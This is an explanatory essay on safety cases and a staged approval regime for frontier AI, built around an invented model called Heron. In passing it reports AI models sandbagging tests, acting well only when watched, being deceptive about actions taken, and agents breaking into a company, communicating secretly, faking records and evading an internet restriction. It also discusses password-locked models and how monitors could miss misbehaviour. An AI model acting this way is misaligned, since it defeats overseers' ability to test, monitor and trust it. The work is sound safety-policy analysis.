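A fall in reported near misses can mean that a model is behaving better or that it is hiding more. A developer could try to tell which by staging failures and seeing how many its monitors catch. If the monitors catch 60 of 100 staged failures and have found 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real ones in total. This estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as staged ones, which is false if the model conceals its failures. An approval body can take a near miss as good evidence of danger, but a record without any is reassuring only to the extent that the monitoring is reliable.

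## The safety case: arguing that a system is safe enough

In several dangerous industries, a company that wants permission to use a system has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The argument is needed because test results and incident records don't show by themselves why a system is safe enough to use.

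### Who has to prove what

Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the regulator has to prove danger before it can step in, the developer can release the model, but if the developer has to prove safety, it can't release the model until someone resolves the doubt. The same evidence therefore leads to different outcomes depending on who has the burden of proof. The burden of proof also affects the developer's incentive to test, since a company can gain by skipping a test that might go badly when the regulator has to prove danger, whereas a missing test counts against a company that has to prove safety.

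Wasil and colleagues proposed the second rule for advanced AI in *Affirmative safety* (2024). A regulator would choose the categories of risk, set a limit for each, and require developers to show that they stay below these limits. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It gives no time period for these figures, but a real rule would need one, since a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year is very different from the same risk per day.

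In the same year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) described how developers could meet such a burden. The examiner assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. The argument must also be about outcomes. Following a standard or running the best available tests isn't enough, because a developer could do both and still build a dangerous model.

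### From reactors to oil platforms

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The chemical industry came next, after a makeshift pipe burst at a plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974 and the explosion killed 28 people. Regulations of 1984 required the operators of the most dangerous chemical sites to send the government a written report on the sites' hazards and how they controlled them.

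Offshore oil platforms had no such requirement on 6 July 1988, when gas exploded on Piper Alpha in the North Sea. The day shift had removed a pump's safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift, who didn't know this, started the pump, and gas leaked out around the plate. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent this mistake, but the crew kept the permit for the valve apart from the one for the pump. The fire killed 167 people. Many of them had gathered in the living quarters to wait for rescue and died there from the smoke.

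A government inspector had visited in June without noticing how badly the permit system worked. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought that more such inspections would not have helped much. In his 1990 report, he recommended that each platform's operator submit a safety case showing, among other things, that the crew would have a refuge where they could survive a fire long enough to escape. He also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department, which promoted oil production, to Britain's general workplace safety regulator. The government accepted his recommendations, and safety cases became a legal requirement for platforms in 1992.

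Britain hasn't had a platform fire on that scale since. This is only weak evidence for safety cases, because such fires were rare before 1988 and operators also changed their equipment and training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### A worked example

A company wants to offer a new model as an online programming assistant. Users can't download it. One danger is that criminals might use it in an attack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid. The company's top claim could be:

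*For the next 12 months, offering this version of the model online as a programming assistant will not create an unacceptable risk of an attack that shuts down an essential service.*

This invented example adapts a sketch by Buhl and colleagues. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The company breaks its top claim into smaller ones that an examiner can check.

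| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The company has found the main ways the model could help such an attack | A risk report that outside security experts have checked | Attackers won't find an important route that everyone missed |
| A model that fails five specified hacking tasks could add little to an attack | Written judgements from named experts | The tasks are no harder than what a real attacker would need |
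| The model fails all five tasks | Test results, and a report from outside hackers who tried to get the best out of it | The model wasn't failing on purpose |
| Better prompts and tools won't change this within 12 months | Records of how much earlier models improved after release | Improvement won't suddenly speed up |

The company also lists the events that would void the case. It would need a new case after 12 months, or sooner if it gave the model new tools or trained it further with more than a tenth of the original computing power. The case would also lapse if somebody stole the weights or got the model to complete one of the five tasks.

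The second row is easy to leave out, but without it the test results show only that the model failed five tests. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for a cybersecurity case, which linked evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

All four sub-claims have to be true for the top claim to follow. If an examiner is 95% confident in each, and their errors would be unrelated, then:

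0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

The examiner can be only about 81% confident in the whole argument. Adding detail can therefore reveal how weak the argument is, which is one of the best reasons to write a safety case. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case with the structure they sketch would be good enough, even for near-term systems.

### Inability, containment and trust

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four ways a developer could argue that an AI system is safe enough. The system might be unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards might prevent it from causing one, or it might be trustworthy even though it could cause one. The fourth argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers, but the developer would then have to argue separately that the advisers can be trusted.

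The programming assistant's case is an inability argument. This is the simplest kind, because a model that can't do something dangerous is safe in that respect, whatever its users intend and however it tends to behave. The developer needs tests that are at least as easy as the real task, and testers who try hard to make the model succeed, because a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is.

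Inability arguments stop working as models improve, because each generation can do more of the things on the list. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody could argue that those models were unable to break into a company. The evidence also gets worse, because a capable model might deliberately fail a test. In sketches from 2024, Anthropic imagined a model whose developer could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, or that it was able to underperform on purpose.

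The developer can then argue that its safeguards would contain the model. If the danger is misuse, the developer needs to know how much time and skill it would take an attacker to get past them. If the danger comes from the model itself, the developer has to assume that the model is trying to get past them and show that it would fail. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, outlines such an argument. Its example is an AI agent that works inside the company that developed it and might leak secret data. Testers build versions of the agent that try to leak data in a copy of its working environment, and the developer counts how often they succeed.

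This doesn't require knowing the model's goals, which is a large advantage. But the testers have to be at least as good at designing attacks as the real agent would be. The sketch also requires the safeguards to work as well in real use as they did in the test. A containment argument therefore also weakens once a model can devise attacks that the testers can't, though later than an inability argument does.

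The remaining argument, that the model's behaviour can be trusted, needs the most ambitious evidence. Ordinary good behaviour isn't enough, particularly if the model can distinguish tests from real use. *Affirmative safety* suggests examining the model's internal workings and training as well as its outputs. It proposes a test for the tools that researchers use to look inside models. Someone trains perhaps 100 models, an unknown number of which follow instructions only when their inputs suggest they are being watched. The researchers have to identify these models using only cases where all the models give identical answers. A tool that passed would provide evidence that no amount of ordinary testing could. In 2024 the paper found no research of this kind that could yet meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

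A different approach is to train the model in a way that should make it honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, works through a method in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers so that a person can judge work too difficult to check alone. The argument holds only if good debating performance implies honesty and the model stays honest after training. Researchers have established neither for highly capable systems, so the sketch is most useful as a list of open research questions.

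Trust in one version of a model doesn't automatically extend to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release, was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. The model was not always truthful with users about which actions it had taken.

### Cases that developers have written

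Google DeepMind and Anthropic both wrote safety cases into their company policies, and in 2025 researchers started applying them to real models. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) presents an inability argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. The researchers gave models five tests of whether they could get around oversight and 11 of whether they understood their own situation. They argued that a model that failed these tests would almost certainly be unable to cause severe harm by scheming, and no model they tested reached a worrying level. A developer could hardly make the same argument for the agents in the Hugging Face incident, which found ways to communicate in secret and experimented with faking their own records.

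Anthropic published a broader assessment in October 2025, its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by sabotage to be very low but not negligible, because it was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it couldn't reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every step. "Moderately confident" is much weaker than the figures that aviation regulators expect, but it probably reflects what the evidence could support.

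All of these cases concern a model that already exists, which Feakins and colleagues regard as the main fault of safety cases for AI. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing only confirms this. An AI developer that examines a finished model and reports no serious problems has left out most of what a safety case should contain, including why it chose its training method and what it changed when it saw a hazard.

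On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed making the safety argument earlier, during training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documents "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and a grading program rewards it for success. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

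Under the guidelines, a developer should fix tasks that reward cheating, set limits on how often a model may recognise tests before training has to stop, and store records where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the training run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Responsibility for the case also counts in the performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run. If nobody responds to an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

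These practices are sensible, but a list of them isn't yet an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would put the industry far ahead of where it is, but he also doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something stopped it, which would fit the lesson from near misses.

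The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not what happens when people start using the model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once a model has wider access, the safety case has to rely more on the model's behaviour.

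OpenAI has also invited outsiders to test some of its claims. In November it signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. As Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months checking whether:

- training gave the models no incentive to work secretly against the company
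- demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour
- the models haven't attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt

This is close to the outline of a trust argument. The claim about detection matters most, because a clean record of internal use is weak evidence if monitors would have missed the attempts. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

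OpenAI's leaders have since proposed extending the burden of proof to the whole industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI left open who would enforce this. It would base the levels partly on how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist conceded that such scores are hard to compare between companies.

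### How a safety case turns into paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer BAE Systems had finished two years earlier, should have identified this danger.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards in the safety case "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", while giving the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's own team accepted the safety case. So did QinetiQ, which was supposed to check it independently but didn't examine it properly. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown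 for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases like this. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found formal compliance also hid danger in Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people who used the equipment help write them. He also wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

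An AI developer could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake, because ten earlier models without a disaster would make the eleventh look safe before anyone had written its safety case. An examiner can make this mistake less likely by checking part of the case directly. For the programming assistant, the examiner might choose one of the five hacking tasks without warning and rerun the test with different people. This takes skilled staff, and Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review cases among the main things regulators and developers still have to build.

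Even a careful team may misjudge the safety of its own system because of confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already think. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned of this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to believe that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe.

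A regulator could pay somebody else to argue against the developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the regulator review a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. The idea therefore has less support in other industries than its name suggests, but an opponent could still be useful, since courts have long relied on opposing lawyers to find the weak points in each other's arguments.

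The opponent would need the same access to the model as the developer's staff, and enough time to run new tests. The regulator should pay the opponent, perhaps from a charge on all applicants, since one hired by the developer may hope to be hired again. OpenAI's guidelines include a cheaper internal version, in which employees write down their dissent and imagine how a run might go wrong before it begins. This could catch some mistakes, but employees who want the run to succeed are a poor substitute for someone whose job is to stop it.

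A more basic objection is that safety engineering is the wrong approach for AI. Engineers mostly deal with complicated machines made of parts they understand. An attacker, unlike a worn pump, looks for gaps in the safety argument, and an AI system might too. Other industries have much less experience with safety cases about deliberate opponents, so AI developers can't simply borrow a proven method. But the containment argument already treats the model as an opponent, and a company that can't write a convincing one has learned something important. Requiring a safety case makes sense even if nobody can write a good one for a certain kind of model, because the developer then doesn't get permission.

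A regulator under political pressure might still accept a poor argument, and a flexible standard such as "convincing" makes this easier than a fixed rule would. The regulator could reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements that no argument can replace, such as a successful shutdown test, and by publishing its reasons for each decision.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety case may conclude that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million. That figure is correct only if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

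total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is unsound × risk if it is unsound)

An unsound argument doesn't mean that a catastrophe will happen. It means that the examiner is back to whatever the risk would have seemed without it. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000:

(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/91,000

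The real risk is about 11 times what the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake in the argument. More precise calculations would hardly help. Even if they lowered the developer's claim from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 1 billion, the total risk would fall only to about 1 in 100,000. Cutting the chance of an unsound argument to 1 in 1,000 would bring the total risk down to about 1 in 500,000.

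For a highly capable model, both of the assumed figures look generous. If the risk without a sound argument were 1 in 10, a 1 in 100 chance of error would leave a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, however small the claimed risk was. The limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, 1 in 10 million a year, would be even harder to meet. With the same chance of error, the risk would have to be below 1 in 100,000 a year even if the argument were worthless, and anyone who already believed that would have little need for the safety case.

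Nobody can measure exactly how likely a safety case is to be wrong, but the chance isn't tiny even in mature industries. Boeing's estimate of how often the 787's batteries would fail turned out to be far too low. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and by September 2026 Anthropic had revised the explanation it gave in July for its models' break-ins. An examiner could record how often later evidence overturned a claim in an approved case, and use that rate as a rough estimate for the next case.

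A second safety argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. Suppose a developer argues both that its safeguards would contain a model and that the model wouldn't try to escape. Like two safety barriers, these arguments can share a flaw. If the monitors and the evidence of good behaviour both depend on the model's written reasoning being honest, both arguments fail if that assumption is false. The examiner should therefore ask which assumptions the two arguments share before giving the developer credit for having two.

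## How an approval process for AI could work, step by step

A safety case gives an examiner an argument to judge. A law also has to specify when the developer must submit a safety case and what it may do with the model in the meantime. *Certified Safe* offers a detailed plan, adapted from how the FAA certifies aircraft designs. Under this plan, a new American agency would oversee a model from the first design until it goes out of use.

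Suppose a developer has a model called Heron, a general-purpose assistant that can browse the web and run programs. The developer wants to give employees access first and then sell access online.

| Stage | What the developer hands in | What the agency can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The amount of computation it expects to use | Exempt Heron or examine it |
| Before training | A description of the model, a timetable, predictions of its abilities, and plans for safety and security | Authorise training, ask for changes or refuse |
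| Training | Test results from partly trained versions | Let training continue, require stronger security or order a pause |
| Testing | Evidence that the finished model meets each requirement | Approve with conditions, ask for more evidence or refuse |
| In use | Incident reports, notice of changes and new test results | Leave the approval in place, fine the developer, or suspend or revoke the approval |

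Agency officials handle the planning stage. For any large project, a board then makes the decisions, including final approval. The board consists of the project's senior officials and inspectors, along with independent machine learning experts.

### Which models to examine

Under the proposal in *Certified Safe*, an agency would examine any model that its developer plans to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure no model was known to have reached in 2024. The developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. The agency could also choose to examine a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design.

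A developer might understate the amount of computation. The proposal treats this as one of the easier problems, because a training run of that size needs a large data centre, which is hard to hide. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities so that nobody could split a model's training across separate orders.

It is harder to stop a fixed threshold from going out of date. When the proposal appeared, the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy was doubling about every two years. If both trends last four years, a model with the same abilities needs 1/64 of the computation, and each unit of computation costs a quarter as much:

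1/64 × 1/4 = 1/256 of the original cost

A model that cost $150 million would then cost about $600,000. So a dangerous model could be far below the threshold, while falling prices would bring many more companies above it. *Certified Safe* rates this among the most serious obstacles to its plan. It suggests several thresholds, the lowest of which would require only reporting, and would let the agency change them.

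The agency could instead examine any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. This criterion is closer to what the agency cares about, but nobody can measure the ability until the model is at least partly trained. By then someone may have stolen the model. A capable model might also deliberately do badly in the tests.

Another option is to regulate the company. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government can license either an activity or the organisation that carries it out. A company licence makes sense for things that affect every model, such as computer security and incident handling. But it could let a trusted company release a dangerous model without close review, and it would miss a new company the agency didn't know about.

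These triggers work better together. A company that spends heavily on training could need a licence to operate, and the agency could use the computation planned for each of its models to decide which to examine before training. A worrying test result could trigger a review of any other model. This system would still miss a small company that used a clever new method and never tested for danger.

### Permission to train

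Heron is well above the threshold, so its developer applies for permission to train it. The application describes the model's design, training data and eventual users. The developer also predicts a range for how well the model will perform at set points in training. For example, it might predict that Heron will complete 20–30% of a set of hacking tasks halfway through training and 40–55% at the end.

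The board examines these predictions closely because they determine how strict the safeguards need to be. The safeguards should be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects. The agency could certify data centres in advance according to the attackers they can keep out, so developers could train a highly capable model only where even a foreign government would struggle to steal it.

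A developer has a reason to predict its model's capabilities accurately, because overestimating them means paying for unnecessary safeguards and underestimating them may mean having to stop halfway. But it could also avoid both problems by giving very wide ranges. *Certified Safe* would accept wide ranges for especially novel models, although those are the models for which the board most needs a warning. The board could make wide ranges more expensive for the developer by requiring security to match the top of the range.

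Anderljung and colleagues compare two kinds of licence. A deployment licence covers release to the public, much like the approval of a medicine. A development licence covers the work before release, and could require protection against theft, a register of incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. They think a deployment licence alone may not be enough, partly because someone could steal or leak a model before release. A company might also keep the model private and sell products invented with it.

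American law already has a rule like this for some dangerous germs and toxins. Most people who possess them must register with the government, follow rules for handling them and accept inspections, even if they don't plan to sell anything.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of the time could be too burdensome. They would reserve licences for the riskiest work, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. It is easier to argue that frontier models meet this condition now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company during a test.

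### Training under supervision

Halfway through training, Heron completes 45% of the hacking tasks instead of the predicted 20–30%. The developer must revise its later predictions, then show either that the new ones are accurate or that the added ability isn't dangerous. It doesn't have to explain the higher score, since perhaps nobody can. If it now expects a much more capable model, it must strengthen its safeguards. The board can also stop training, for instance if Heron matches the best existing models when training is only a third complete.

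This supervision fails if the tests miss an ability, or if the developer quietly runs fewer tests than it agreed to because they are expensive. Inspectors can visit without warning, but according to *Certified Safe*, it is uncertain how often they would catch a developer that neglected its safeguards.

During the same months, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must achieve. This saves time, because training takes months anyway. The agency is mainly responsible for the list of requirements, and the developer drafts a plan of tests. Aviation requirements can be very precise. An airliner's emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. For Heron, the list might include these invented requirements:

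- skilled attackers need at least 200 hours to get useful help with an attack on a power grid
- Heron stops when told to in all of 3,000 staged tasks
- staff notice at least 95% of staged escapes within ten minutes

According to *Certified Safe*, requirements should be specific, testers should be able to show that a model meets them, and the full list should cover everything that matters. These aims conflict because precise requirements are easy to test, but a long list of them can look complete and still miss the real danger. *Certified Safe* therefore suggests relying more on general principles at first, while the agency has little experience. This would give the board more discretion but leave the developer less certain about what it has to prove.

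### A gate for internal use

*Certified Safe* counts a developer's internal use of a model as deployment that needs approval. It suggests that the requirements could differ, with fewer checks for bias if only trusted employees will use the model. But the plan doesn't make internal use a separate step on the way to release. Developers will usually want their staff to use a new model as soon as possible, so a quicker decision that covers only internal use would help.

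For Heron, the developer could submit the results of staged escape tests, a list of the teams that will use the model and the tools it will have, and a plan for monitoring it. An inspector based at the company could decide within days and refer unusual cases to the board. The inspector might approve Heron for two teams but deny it internet access, ask for another escape test, or refuse approval.

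An approval requirement at this point would still come too late for the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, and for the OpenAI agent that got around an internet restriction during training. Permission to train should therefore also cover testing and limit what the model can access, much as an experimental aircraft must stay inside its test area.

The law would also have to define internal use, because developers try out partly trained models all the time. One workable definition is that internal use begins when a model can affect something outside its own test, such as the company's code, its servers or the training of another model. Safety researchers would need faster permission to study a model under tight restrictions, since delaying their work could make the model more dangerous.

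A dishonest developer could copy Heron as soon as training ended and secretly give the copy to its engineers. *Certified Safe* considers this one of the hardest kinds of cheating to catch, and recommends protecting employees who report it, and perhaps paying them. An employee revealed Volkswagen's emissions cheating to regulators in August 2015, against his supervisors' instructions. In 2021, the American financial regulator paid more than $500 million to people who reported wrongdoing.

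### The tests and the decision

Once Heron is finished, the developer runs the agreed tests and sends the agency each result as soon as it is ready. The agency, which has complete access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests without saying beforehand which ones, and adds private tests of its own. The testers should use whatever methods users will have. If customers will be able to train Heron further, the testers have to try that too, because a little extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

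Suppose Heron meets every requirement except one, because skilled attackers needed only 60 hours instead of 200. The board can ask for more evidence, or decide that Heron can't meet the requirement as it stands. The developer can then retrain the model, but it will have to repeat a large share of the tests. The developer can also ask for a narrower licence, such as one that allows it to offer Heron only to customers whose identity it has checked, and without the tool that runs programs.

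Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how the level of risk could determine the conditions:

| What the assessment finds | What the developer may do |
|---|---|
| Severe harm is extremely unlikely | Release the model without special restrictions |
| No severe risk, but a lot of uncertainty | Release it with careful monitoring, which could end after perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses and safe use in others | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks or a ban on certain uses |
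| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably control | Keep it secure, don't release it, and consider deleting it |

Heron belongs in the third row. The board's approval would list the permitted uses and make every other use illegal. It could also set rules for monitoring the model and shutting it down in an emergency.

This step fails if the results are false or the board sees the wrong model. *Certified Safe* describes research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model until someone enters a password. A developer could show the agency a locked version and sell the unlocked one, or replace the approved model with another. The agency could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anybody alters them. That would identify the approved file, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the company's servers were running it.

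### Staged release

An approved model doesn't have to go to everyone at once. Drug trials already work in steps, and researchers use the results of each to plan the next. Heron's licence could do the same, with these invented limits:

| Stage | Users | Tools | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 employees | No internet access | 100,000 tasks |
| 2 | 20 companies chosen by the agency | Web browsing | 1 million tasks |
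| 3 | Customers with a confirmed identity | Web browsing and a restricted program runner | 10 million tasks |
| 4 | The public | Web browsing | None |

In this process, a licensed developer learns by trial and error from real use, and the agency limits how much damage each mistake can do.

The 3/n rule can help decide how far to widen access. If Heron completes 100,000 tasks without a serious failure, the agency can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, provided that monitors would have noticed a failure and that later tasks will be similar. At that rate, stage 2 could still produce as many as 30 failures. The agency should allow stage 2 only if it could accept 30 failures of this type. It might accept 30 cases in which Heron deletes a customer's files, but not 30 in which it shuts down a hospital's computers. After n tasks without a failure:

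largest next stage = number of failures the agency could accept × n ÷ 3

If it could accept 30 failures, each stage could be ten times as large as all earlier use, and Heron would reach a billion tasks in four more steps. If it could accept only three, each stage could be no larger than all earlier use, and reaching a billion would take 14 steps. Expanding use in stages is therefore quick when the possible failures are minor and very slow when they are serious. A failure at any stage would also require a new calculation and probably a repair.

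Some dangers won't appear in the early stages. Criminals are unlikely to be among 20 carefully chosen companies, so the agency will learn little about misuse from stage 2. A security flaw that Heron writes into a program in March may not cause trouble until the following year. Other problems arise only at scale, for instance when millions of copies react to the same news in the same way. A model that understands its situation might also behave well until it has more freedom. Staged release can't protect against an irreversible disaster on the first day, so the agency has to rule that out before stage 1.

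### When to stop testing

However long the agency tests Heron, it can't be certain that it has found every flaw. It needs a way to decide when further testing is no longer worth the wait. The simplest approach uses two comparisons:

- releasing now is better than never releasing if the benefit is greater than the probability of harm × the size of the harm
- testing further is better than releasing now if the risk it removes is greater than the cost of the delay

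The numbers in this example are invented. Heron would benefit society by $100 million a month for 12 months, until better models replace it. There is a 1% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would do $5 billion of damage a month until somebody stopped it. Two more months of testing would have a 60% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, and the developer could then fix it.

| | Online access, flaw found in 1 month | Online access, flaw found in 10 months | Published weights, damage lasts 5 years |
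|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if the flaw exists | $5 billion | $50 billion | $300 billion |
| Expected damage if released now | $50 million | $500 million | $3 billion |
| Benefit if released now | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Risk removed by two months of testing | $30 million | $300 million | $1.8 billion |
| Cost of a two-month delay | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
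| Expected damage after testing | $20 million | $200 million | $1.2 billion |
| Benefit after the delay | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Best decision | Release now | Test, then release | Don't publish |

The model and the chance of a flaw are the same in all three columns, which differ only in how long it takes to stop the damage. If the developer can find the flaw and withdraw Heron within a month, the delay from more testing loses more benefit than the testing prevents in damage. If the flaw stays hidden for ten months, testing is worth the delay. If the developer publishes the weights and nobody can withdraw them, the expected damage exceeds the benefit even after testing. The agency could still approve online access without allowing the weights to be published.

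In the middle column, testing is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw is above about 0.7%, and in the right-hand column whenever it is above about 0.1%. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know the exact probability, and experts who disagree about it may still agree that it is above the relevant figure.

When harm is irreversible, waiting is also valuable because it lets the agency decide later, with more evidence. If the agency waits a month and learns that Heron is safe, it can still approve it, but if it lets the developer publish the weights and then learns that Heron is dangerous, it can't undo the release. So when new evidence is likely to arrive soon, waiting is worth more than the table shows.

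Both the benefit and the harm also depend on what people can already use. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. Likewise, if a similar assistant is already on sale, two months without Heron should count as a loss only of what Heron does better.

The calculation doesn't work for a catastrophe from which nobody could recover, because a high enough estimate of the benefits could justify almost any risk of human extinction. For harm of this kind, the agency needs a fixed limit on the probability, regardless of the promised benefits.

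### Wrong refusals

An examiner can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one, and a stricter test usually means more mistakes of the second kind. Suppose the two months of testing also wrongly reject 5% of safe models. In the middle column, the expected loss is:

0.05 × 0.99 × $1 billion ≈ $50 million

That is half of the $100 million that society would otherwise have gained from the testing.

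People notice wrong approvals much more than wrong refusals or delays. *Certified Safe* describes how an American company began selling a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, in 1937 after testing only its taste, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Everybody could see what had gone wrong, but when a regulator delays a good medicine, nobody can say for certain which patients it would have saved. Officials who fear criticism therefore have a reason to refuse too often.

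Wrongly refusing to approve an AI model can even make the world more dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for criminals can also find them for hospitals, which could then repair their software. Anderljung and colleagues worry that badly designed rules would slow research on making AI reliable and safe. The agency could guard against excessive caution by publishing its estimate of the harm each delay causes. If similar models in other countries then caused no harm, that would be evidence, though not proof, that the agency had been too strict.

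### Changes after approval

Developers often retrain a model to fix a problem users have found. *Certified Safe* would generally let customers keep using the model during the repair. The developer would have to tell the agency in advance, and after a significant change somebody would repeat a sample of the tests.

Other changes deserve more caution. A new tool, wider permissions or weaker monitoring could make Heron dangerous even if the model stayed the same, so the developer should need fresh approval for each, though a stricter filter could require only a notice. Small changes can also add up. If the developer retrains Heron slightly every week, each version will look much like the one before, but after a year the model could be very different. The agency should therefore compare each new version with the one it originally approved.

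A model can also become more capable even if its developer doesn't change it. Researchers discovered that sufficiently capable models immediately did better when asked to work through a problem in steps, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. People also write software that lets a model check its own work or try a task many times. The agency would therefore have to repeat its tests periodically, using the best methods available at the time.

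### When the agency is late

Refusing an incomplete application at the deadline is straightforward, but it is harder to decide what should happen if the evidence is complete and the agency hasn't finished reading it. Automatic approval would reward a developer for sending more documents than the agency could handle, while automatic refusal would let the agency block a model by doing nothing.

Staged release allows a compromise in which the developer would keep the permission it already had but could not move on to the next stage. The agency would return part of the fee, and a senior official would have to decide within, say, two weeks. This would delay the developer somewhat without exposing the public to new risk.

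The agency would still need to be fast. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, but an AI model could be out of date after 11 months. An AI agency would handle far fewer applications than the FAA's certification service, which employs more than 1,400 people, and it could begin its review during training. But it couldn't meet short deadlines with a few dozen staff.

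### Withdrawing approval

If Heron turns out to be dangerous, the agency can suspend its approval, and the developer can stop all online access within minutes, as long as the developer controls every copy. The agency can later restore the approval, or revoke it and fine the developer.

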